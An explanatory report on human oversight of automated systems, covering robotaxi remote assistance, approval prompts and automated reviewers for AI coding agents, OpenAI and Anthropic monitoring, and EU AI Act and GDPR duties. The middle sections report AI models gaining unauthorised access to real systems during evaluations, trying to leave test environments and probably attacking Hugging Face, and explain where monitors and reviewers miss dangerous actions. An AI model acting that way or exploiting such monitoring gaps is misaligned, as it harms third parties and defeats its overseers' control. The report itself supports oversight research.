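Hiring enough people for the worst case is simple but wasteful. To answer all 1,000 cars within two minutes, the company in the example would need 250 assistants, but only about four would be busy at a normal moment. The rest would have little to do and get little practice. Staff on call cost less, but they arrive after the queue has formed.

Waymo mainly chose to let its cars decide more on their own. It updated the fleet with information about power cuts so that cars cross dark junctions with fewer requests. If requests fell by 90%, the example would need 10 assistants instead of 100. But fewer requests also mean fewer human second opinions at junctions where a wrong decision could injure someone. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often assistants used to correct the software, which Waymo has not published. All seven companies in the Senate inquiry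 declined to disclose even how often their assistants intervene.

Staff can also answer many similar requests at once. Waymo's staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out instead of giving each car that context separately. But a mistake then reaches every car in the region, much as a bad configuration file reached all of Cloudflare's machines. A shared answer also misses local differences. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car following the four-way-stop rule could have driven against an officer's signals.

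Every car needs a default action for when nobody answers. Stopping is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but many stopped cars can block an ambulance. Aurora's trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre instead, such as pulling off the freeway. A taxi could park after waiting for a minute, but this would strand its passenger. It would also need free space at the kerb, and if it was waiting at the mouth of a junction, it might have to make the manoeuvre it was unsure about to get there. Requesting confirmation a block earlier would give it more options but produce some unnecessary requests.

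Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, can also reduce demand on its assistants. It told the inquiry that it monitors their workload and, besides activating more staff or moving work to another centre, makes fewer taxis available when necessary. People then lose rides, possibly when public transport is failing too. Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. The alert would catch the example's jump from 8 to 200 requests a minute almost at once, but getting the cars off the road would take longer.

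### What regulators require of remote staff

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that define remote drivers and remote assistants separately. Remote drivers need a special permit, while assistants need only a valid driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) adds that a foreign licence counts, and that assistants must have training and be able to immobilise a car. The requirements cover commercial services as well as tests, under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

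Other provisions address what went wrong in December. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, using staff who know the car's situation. When officials order cars out of an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports. The department can also restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours; previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

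The 30-second limit applies to officials' calls, so a company could meet it while its cars wait much longer for an assistant. The Assembly's overview mentions no minimum number of assistants. San Francisco had asked for further requirements, including mandatory emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them.

Companies must also report "immobilizations" and say whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, so a car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes before getting an answer would not be included. At most about 60 of the 1,593 stops in December would qualify. The utilities commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its regular reports as confidential and released the December figures voluntarily.

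The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey's office published its report. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked the national road-safety agency to investigate.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, licensed operators would be responsible for detecting and handling problems on journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so operators did not yet need this licence in 2026.

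Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a driverless vehicle to make a low-risk stop if it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The vehicle must then propose a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", who decides whether to approve it. In these cases a company cannot shorten the queue of requests by letting the car decide, so it has to prevent the requests or provide enough supervisors to answer them.

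## AI agents: approving each action or setting standing rules

A driverless taxi requests human help when its software encounters an unclear situation. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Its maker, Anthropic, has since published unusually detailed figures on how people respond to these requests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or messaging other agents. Given a goal, the agent's language model makes a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. The agent continues until it finishes or gets stuck, or until someone stops it. It may also give parts of the work to other agents, which make their own tool calls.

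Harm often comes from a sequence of actions, as with Knight Capital's orders, which looked ordinary one at a time. Suppose a manager asks an agent for a report on late payments that her colleagues can read. The agent opens the customer database, copies names and debts into a report, and puts it on a web page. It may have permission for each step, but if the page is public, the agent has published the customers' debts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that when agents run for hours or days, checking single actions does not show where those actions are leading.

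### What people do with approval prompts

Users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A careful user would also approve 97 per cent of requests if that many were harmless, so such a rate does not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts, although people also reject plans because they prefer another design.

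A controlled test gives better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic put the same commands to an automated reviewer, with these results:

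| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the automated reviewer caught 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so a developer guarding her company's database might do better. But low stakes do not easily explain why their performance fell during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to make automated review the default.

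By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had already written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study drew on two samples. The first contained 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from the service customers use to build their own agents. It covered thousands of customers but showed each action in isolation. The second contained about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, which showed the work from start to finish but only in one product.

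Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. In Baum and Laux's terms, they move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

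The Decoder interprets the same figures more cautiously, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Someone who interrupts for these reasons is paying attention, but may still overlook a dangerous command. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

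Watching an agent is easiest when its turns are short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September. A person who has to watch for 45 minutes in case something goes wrong faces the vigilance problem that Gaube and colleagues describe.

The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This form of escalation works only if the agent detects its own uncertainty. The study did not establish whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments.

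In the sample of single tool calls, 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks involved a person in some way, compared with 67 per cent on complex tasks. Only 0.8 per cent of all calls appeared irreversible, but at that rate an agent that makes 1,000 calls would make about eight of them.

A Claude model produced these classifications, and staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules. In validation, the model sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true shares are probably lower. Anthropic also could not tell whether a customer reviewed the work later or whether an apparent financial trade was only a test. Nearly half of the calls concerned software engineering, where people can run the result to see whether it works. The data cover one company's models and do not show how often a person's involvement prevented harm.

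Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while the agent makes most decisions about how to do it. People might therefore supervise better by reviewing a plan than by approving each command, but only if the agent then follows the plan.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

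Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight "degrades the overseer". Their position paper applies Bainbridge's irony of automation to AI agents. An agent's user has to pursue her own task while judging each proposed action as an expert would, remembering the plan and anticipating side effects. The agent produces text faster than she can read it, so she relies on quick judgements. She also does less of the work herself and gradually loses the skill she needs to judge it.

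The steps of the argument have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong suggestions from automated systems | Experiments in several fields, mostly with systems other than agents |
| Developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts | A study of experienced developers, who trusted the agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests |
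| Repeated approvals tire people | Users' own accounts and reports from companies that make agents |
| Using AI weakens skills and critical thinking | Studies of other uses of AI, including an early one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model |
| Supervising agents weakens the ability to supervise them | Inference from the evidence above |
| Poor supervision then makes the agents harder to supervise | Inference, which the paper presents as a potential feedback loop |

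The feedback loop would work through training. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings and judge agents partly by how often users approve their work. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, her approval counts as a success, and training may favour confident summaries over ones that invite scrutiny. Studies of chatbots support part of this, having found that users prefer models that agree with them. The paper does not show the whole loop in a deployed agent.

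Anthropic's test with planted commands supports the claim about tiredness, but it followed people only within a session. They may recover after a night's sleep, whereas lost expertise takes longer to rebuild. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The usage study found that people do adapt, but partly by approving fewer actions, which does not show that they catch more errors.

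The paper recommends changes to both the software and the job. Developers could ask a user to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or to state the assumption behind an approval. They could also group related changes for her to review together. Employers could require breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly work without AI, and bar people from giving approvals they would benefit from.

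Employers could also measure how well people supervise. One warning sign is that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Another, which is new in the paper, is that a reviewer no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. Employers could test reviewers more directly by planting errors, and a few are enough to expose a serious problem. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors has a 92 per cent chance of catching at least four out of five planted ones. For a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance is about 1 in 700.

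Such measurements are workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. The paper did not test its remedies together on people supervising agents. Many of the remedies also take time, so they suit a developer approving a few consequential changes better than a company running thousands of agents.

### Rules that apply without asking

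Developers can avoid most prompts by sorting actions in advance. In its automated mode, Claude Code applies these rules:

1. It lets the agent read and search files without review, because neither changes anything. It also allows actions that match the user's own narrow rules.
2. It lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, where version control keeps earlier copies that the user can restore.
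3. It sends everything else, including most commands, web requests and the starting of other agents, to an automated reviewer.

In this mode, the program suspends user rules so broad that they would let almost any code skip the reviewer.

A sandbox is an isolated workspace that limits the effects of an agent's actions instead of sorting the actions. If an agent deletes every file in its sandbox, the files outside remain. Anthropic calls this approach safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and open the sandbox for any task that needs the internet.

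Access limits restrict what an agent can reach. For example, an agent that summarises invoices can be allowed to read them but not pay them. A spending limit, like the capital threshold that Knight Capital lacked, caps the agent's total spending however many purchases it makes. But neither limit would stop an agent with legitimate access to customer records from putting them in the wrong report.

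The automated reviewer is meant to catch such misjudgements. It is a language model that compares each proposed action with the user's instructions and a list of forbidden effects, such as destroying data or sending it outside the company. Inside Anthropic, it blocked an agent from taking full administrative control of an account when the user wanted only read access to billing.

In the review, a fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check re-examines the actions it flags. Of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent, while the two together blocked 0.4 per cent.

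The second check also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6 to 17 per cent on a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate with the second check could be anywhere between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. A user who only asks an agent to tidy up a project has not said what it may delete, so the reviewer has to infer it.

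When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks a person to step in, or shuts down if nobody is available. The reviewer never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants one of these has to leave the mode or run the command herself.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team subscribers to Claude Code, and in October it announced an extension of the mode to most of its apps. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the mode, also advised using it in isolated environments.

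Evidence from real use also favours automated review, but less conclusively than the controlled test. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. Another model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

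### Monitoring whole sequences, and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI tried out a model designed to work unattended for long periods, first giving it to a limited group of staff. It saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had not captured, so it paused access and built a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions. If the sequence seems to be crossing a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

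OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. No outside body graded the results. OpenAI then restored limited access.

OpenAI did not find until 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out an attack between 11 and 13 July on Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and Ghosh work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August.

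OpenAI also strengthened its sandboxes and designed its networks so that compromising one component would not be enough to give an agent internet access. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain capability use tools. Fast detectors check each small piece of a model's output and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the full sequence.

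OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern. If the alert indicates that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, the system pages several teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Knight's technicians had no such instruction. Together, the two 30-minute periods still leave time for harm, because an agent that acts every five seconds can take 720 actions in an hour. The monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing that it covers.

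Anthropic also paused some work, and Fortune reported that it was the second leading AI company to disclose such a step (Nolan, 2026). On 30 July, it had disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on such models for several weeks.

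Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of records afterwards. It now uses a program that detects a model's attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It built a similar program for training, with changes to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

Stopping is a safer default for these agents than for aircraft, which can crash, or taxis, which can block an ambulance. An agent that stops in the middle of an experiment wastes time and computing. The pauses also gave people weeks to inspect systems they could not have followed in operation. Each company decided for itself when it had done enough to resume.

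### One AI system checking another

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 370 a second. An automated monitor checked each decision before it took effect and blocked about 1 in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. If people had spent 30 seconds reviewing each decision, Anthropic would have needed about 33,600 reviewers a day, more than one for each agent.

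The share of actions blocked does not show how accurate the monitor is, because it could have been the same even if the monitor had missed most of the dangerous actions. The test results for Claude Code's reviewer do not show this monitor's accuracy either. That reviewer wrongly blocked 1 in 250 harmless actions, far more often than this monitor blocked anything, so the two must differ in their settings or in the actions they review.

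A second system reads records after the agents have acted. Each week it flags about 100,000 for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most urgent cases to people. Staff therefore see about one case for every 2,000 flagged records, and the system's ranking determines which ones. Also reading a random 50 of the rest would be a weak check on that ranking. Even if staff found nothing serious in those 50, there could still be almost 6,000 serious cases a week among the records they hadn't read.

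Adding a second checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 11 per cent of dangerous actions, 1.2 per cent get past both when their errors are independent, and 11 per cent when they miss the same ones. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer allowed 116 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of these, but would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the automated reviewer's. Letting the testers also veto commands would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Two language models might share even more mistakes, especially if their developers trained them on similar material.

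Anthropic tries to keep the agent from influencing its reviewer by showing the reviewer only the user's messages and the proposed actions, not the agent's explanations. When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything it does may look authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the instruction when the first agent gives it, and reviews the second agent's actions before returning the results.

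Outside testers can find faults the developer missed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's reviewer with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent, across attacks that included a set Anthropic had never seen. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the reviewer probably misses a smaller share in ordinary use.

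Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a machine's warnings. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had correctly flagged some faulty training environments, but that reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, leaving the environments in use for longer. The company is now tightening the grounds for dismissing a warning. It also acknowledged that its audits of models before release had not warned of misalignment as severe as that behind the summer's incidents, and it has since added tests for the behaviour.

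OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let outsiders see more. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that OpenAI will regularly publish accounts of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI systems. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes Anthropic's plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. With that access, the evaluators could draw their own sample of the actions that the monitors allowed and estimate how many the monitors should have stopped.

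## European law: a duty of human oversight meets systems too fast to watch

The companies that build AI agents have largely chosen their own safeguards. The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. Annex I adds AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

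The duty does not apply yet. Most of these systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The oversight requirement will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Some papers and guides from 2026 still use the old date, including an article for deployers from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

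### Article 14 and Article 26

The Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their name, and deployers, which use it. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Under paragraph 2, the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore supplements those requirements rather than replacing them.

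Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under paragraph 4, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand and monitor the system, guard against automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system.

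Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of names. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The word "separately" matters because one person's judgement can influence another's. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes two forms of double checking. One person can review another's decision, or, to prevent this influence, each can judge the case without knowing what the other thinks.

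The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

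Article 26 sets no ratio of overseers to decisions and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Banks and other regulated financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. This provision covers only monitoring, so they must still assign competent overseers.

### A payment blocked in 50 milliseconds

Suppose a bank's fraud filter checks 100 payments a second, spends 50 milliseconds on each and blocks one in 1,000. It would check 8.64 million payments a day and block 8,640 of them.

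Such a filter is probably not high-risk. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines leave out systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud. Welfare is different: the European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes a program that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a case handler then assesses each flagged claim. The payment filter still shows what paragraph 4 would demand of a fast system:

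| What overseers must be able to do | How it would work with the filter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system and monitor it for anomalies | Staff follow the share of payments blocked, by hour, country and type of customer |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Analysts who review blocked payments learn not to assume that each one is fraudulent |
| Interpret the output | The filter gives its reasons, such as a new device or an unusual amount |
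| Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation | An analyst can release a blocked payment afterwards, but may be unable to recover one that went through |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Staff can switch the filter off, if someone has decided what then happens to payments |

The bank could review every blocked payment. At five minutes each, this would take 90 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Checking the payments that the filter lets through would take about 9,000 analysts, even at 30 seconds each, and most of the money would be gone before anyone looked. People can therefore correct wrongful blocks much more easily than missed fraud.

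The stop function presents the same choice that Cloudflare faced with its bot filter. When the bank's filter is off, the bank can let all payments through, which allows criminals to empty accounts, or block them all, which leaves customers unable to buy food. It might instead switch to a simple rule that holds only large payments to new recipients.

### What "during use" can mean

On a strict reading, a person must be able to affect each decision before it does harm. The text partly supports this, because overseers must be able to override the output "in any particular situation". The EDPS report, which disclaims any legal interpretation, also treats real-time oversight as the most consequential kind, since a person can still step in before the output takes effect. A bank that followed the strict reading would have to hold many more payments for human review and lose much of the filter's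 speed.

A broader reading relies on the word "period". A filter may be in use for years, and staff who watch its totals, adjust its thresholds, release wrongly blocked payments and can switch it off are overseeing it throughout that time. The article also lists "reverse" alongside "override", and people can reverse an output only after the system has produced it. Baum and Laux likewise argue that anticipatory oversight can fit Article 14.

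The broader reading fits the text better, mainly because paragraph 5 explicitly requires people to confirm every decision, but only for one type of system. This suggests that the general duty does not require it. But paragraph 5 adds to the general duty and does not define it, so this argument is not conclusive.

Even on the broader reading, a hard limit alone would probably not be enough, because no person would be overseeing the filter while it is in use. A limit combined with monitoring is more likely to be enough. Suppose the bank caps blocks at 600 in any ten minutes, ten times the usual number. A faulty update that blocked every payment would reach the cap in six seconds. The filter would then switch to the simple rule and page a member of staff with the authority to decide what to do next.

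Monitoring aggregate results protects people less when a single output can do irreversible harm. If an emergency line wrongly gives a heart attack low priority, the patient may die before any average changes. Because paragraph 3 makes the required oversight depend on risk, the same arrangement could be lawful for one system and inadequate for another.

Official guidance has not settled the question. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, so a company cannot avoid the high-risk duties by adding a reviewer. The draft covers which systems have to meet those duties. The Commission planned separate guidelines for 2026 on how to apply the requirements, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

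A European standard on human oversight is also in preparation. The draft, published by the German standards body DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN says it sets out concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. If the Commission lists the final version in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Because the standard is written for every sector, it may still leave each provider to work out what human oversight means for a system that acts within 50 milliseconds.

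### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 14 concerns how a provider designs a system, while Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, concerns decisions about a particular person. Article 22, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

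Exceptions apply where the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the result.

Article 22 does not depend on the AI Act's risk classes, so it could cover the payment filter. A blocked coffee purchase is probably too trivial to count, but a frozen account that stops a tenant from paying her rent may well be significant enough.

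In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a person was to repay, and a lender had refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. If the court had agreed, the applicant could not have used Article 22 against the agency, and the lender would often have been unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

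Having an employee act on the score before a refusal therefore does not necessarily take the case outside Article 22. If the bank in the example bought its fraud scores from another company and blocked every payment above a fixed score, the company that supplied the scores might be making the decision. Openlayer, which sells software for testing AI, concludes that human oversight is now a design requirement at the scoring stage. That goes further than the ruling, which did not prescribe how to design a scoring system and left the German court to decide whether an exception applied.

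In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. The proposal would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for lenders to automate loan refusals. The proposal is in a separate bill from the AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and left Article 22 unchanged.

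### What counts as real intervention

Article 22 would mean little if a company could avoid it by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities therefore advised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

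The EDPS report goes further and advises deployers to presume that a system is deciding by itself where people rely heavily on its recommendations. One of the report's examples is VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An audit found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, though that figure alone does not show why they agreed.

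In Poland, the reasons for agreement were clearer. Between 2014 and 2019, a program sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared questions from their superiors.

For systems that make too many decisions to check individually, the EDPS accepts sampling but points out that a person whose case isn't sampled gets no correction. It recommends checking more of the risky or uncertain cases and making sure that the sample covers different groups of people.

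In 2026 the EDPS followed the report with a checklist for EU institutions. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the checklist covers whether an organisation has trained its reviewers, keeps logs, lets people appeal, investigates the causes of failures and gives staff the authority to override or suspend the system. Its suggested metrics include reaction times, the share of errors detected and how often reviewers override the output.

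DLA Piper notes that a low override rate does not by itself show careless review. Checking how often overrides are correct is more informative. Suppose 60 per cent of the payments the filter blocks are genuine. Releasing payments at random would then be right 60 per cent of the time. If later records show that 62 per cent of the payments an analyst released were genuine, her review adds almost nothing, whereas 95 per cent would mean she is catching many of the filter's mistakes.

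### Do oversight duties work?

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 pretrial experiment with Chen, collected 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. They were laws, bills, official guidance and documents about disputed American risk-scoring tools. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 required human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He compared the policies' assumptions about people with the research on how people use algorithms.

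Green found little support for any of the three approaches. Agencies can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion often made outcomes worse. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output, which are supposed to make oversight meaningful, sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

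He also cites London police officers who judged matches from a live face-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. The AI Act allows legislators to waive the two-person check in some fields, including policing.

However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green also inferred the likely effect of the 41 policies from other studies, rather than measuring what happened where governments adopted them. Those studies mostly concern a person judging one case at a time. They are evidence against the strict reading of Article 14, but provide little evidence about whether staff can supervise a system by monitoring its totals.

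The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, tested the assumption more directly. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues studied 1,400 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany. Some decided without advice, while others received recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which had safeguards against bias.

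The EDPS reports that participants were no more inclined to follow the fair system than the unfair one. Their choices were less biased by gender when they used the fair system, although their own prejudices still had an effect. The employer's choice of system therefore did more to reduce discrimination than the presence of a human reviewer. The EDPS does not give the size of these effects.

In interviews and workshops, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. More training would not necessarily change that. Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but not what Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions", so a recruiter can meet these requirements and still see her job as filling the post quickly.

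### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and any planned human oversight. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Similarly, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

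The agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the role of the algorithm would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
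| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Spotting a stolen card needs little discretion, so a well-tested filter could mostly decide by itself. Green warns that too much human involvement in such decisions may make them worse. Closing a customer's account for suspected fraud needs more discretion, because someone has to weigh her explanation.

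Green would require an agency that relies on human oversight to test that oversight before the system goes live, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the staff who will do the work. The bank could give its analysts 500 old payments whose outcomes it knows. If they were no better than chance at releasing the genuine ones, the bank could not count their review as a safeguard.

Green wrote for governments, and a private bank has no council to approve its software. A financial regulator could approve it instead, though with less public debate. If the filter retrained itself every night, the approval would soon be out of date unless it also covered planned changes, as Article 43(4) of the AI Act allows.

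According to DLA Piper, Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and to describe its human oversight, internal governance and complaint procedures. But a deployer can describe its oversight completely even if that oversight does not work. The article does not require deployers to run an experiment with the intended reviewers or get the public's approval.

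Johann Laux, of Baum and Laux, starts from the possibility that overseers will be biased, careless or too close to the company. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he takes from democratic theory the idea that institutions earn trust by preparing for such failings. The EDPS sets out his six principles:

- **Justification.** The organisation explains why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
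- **Periodic mandates.** Overseers serve for limited terms or rotate.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people or bodies share the supervision.
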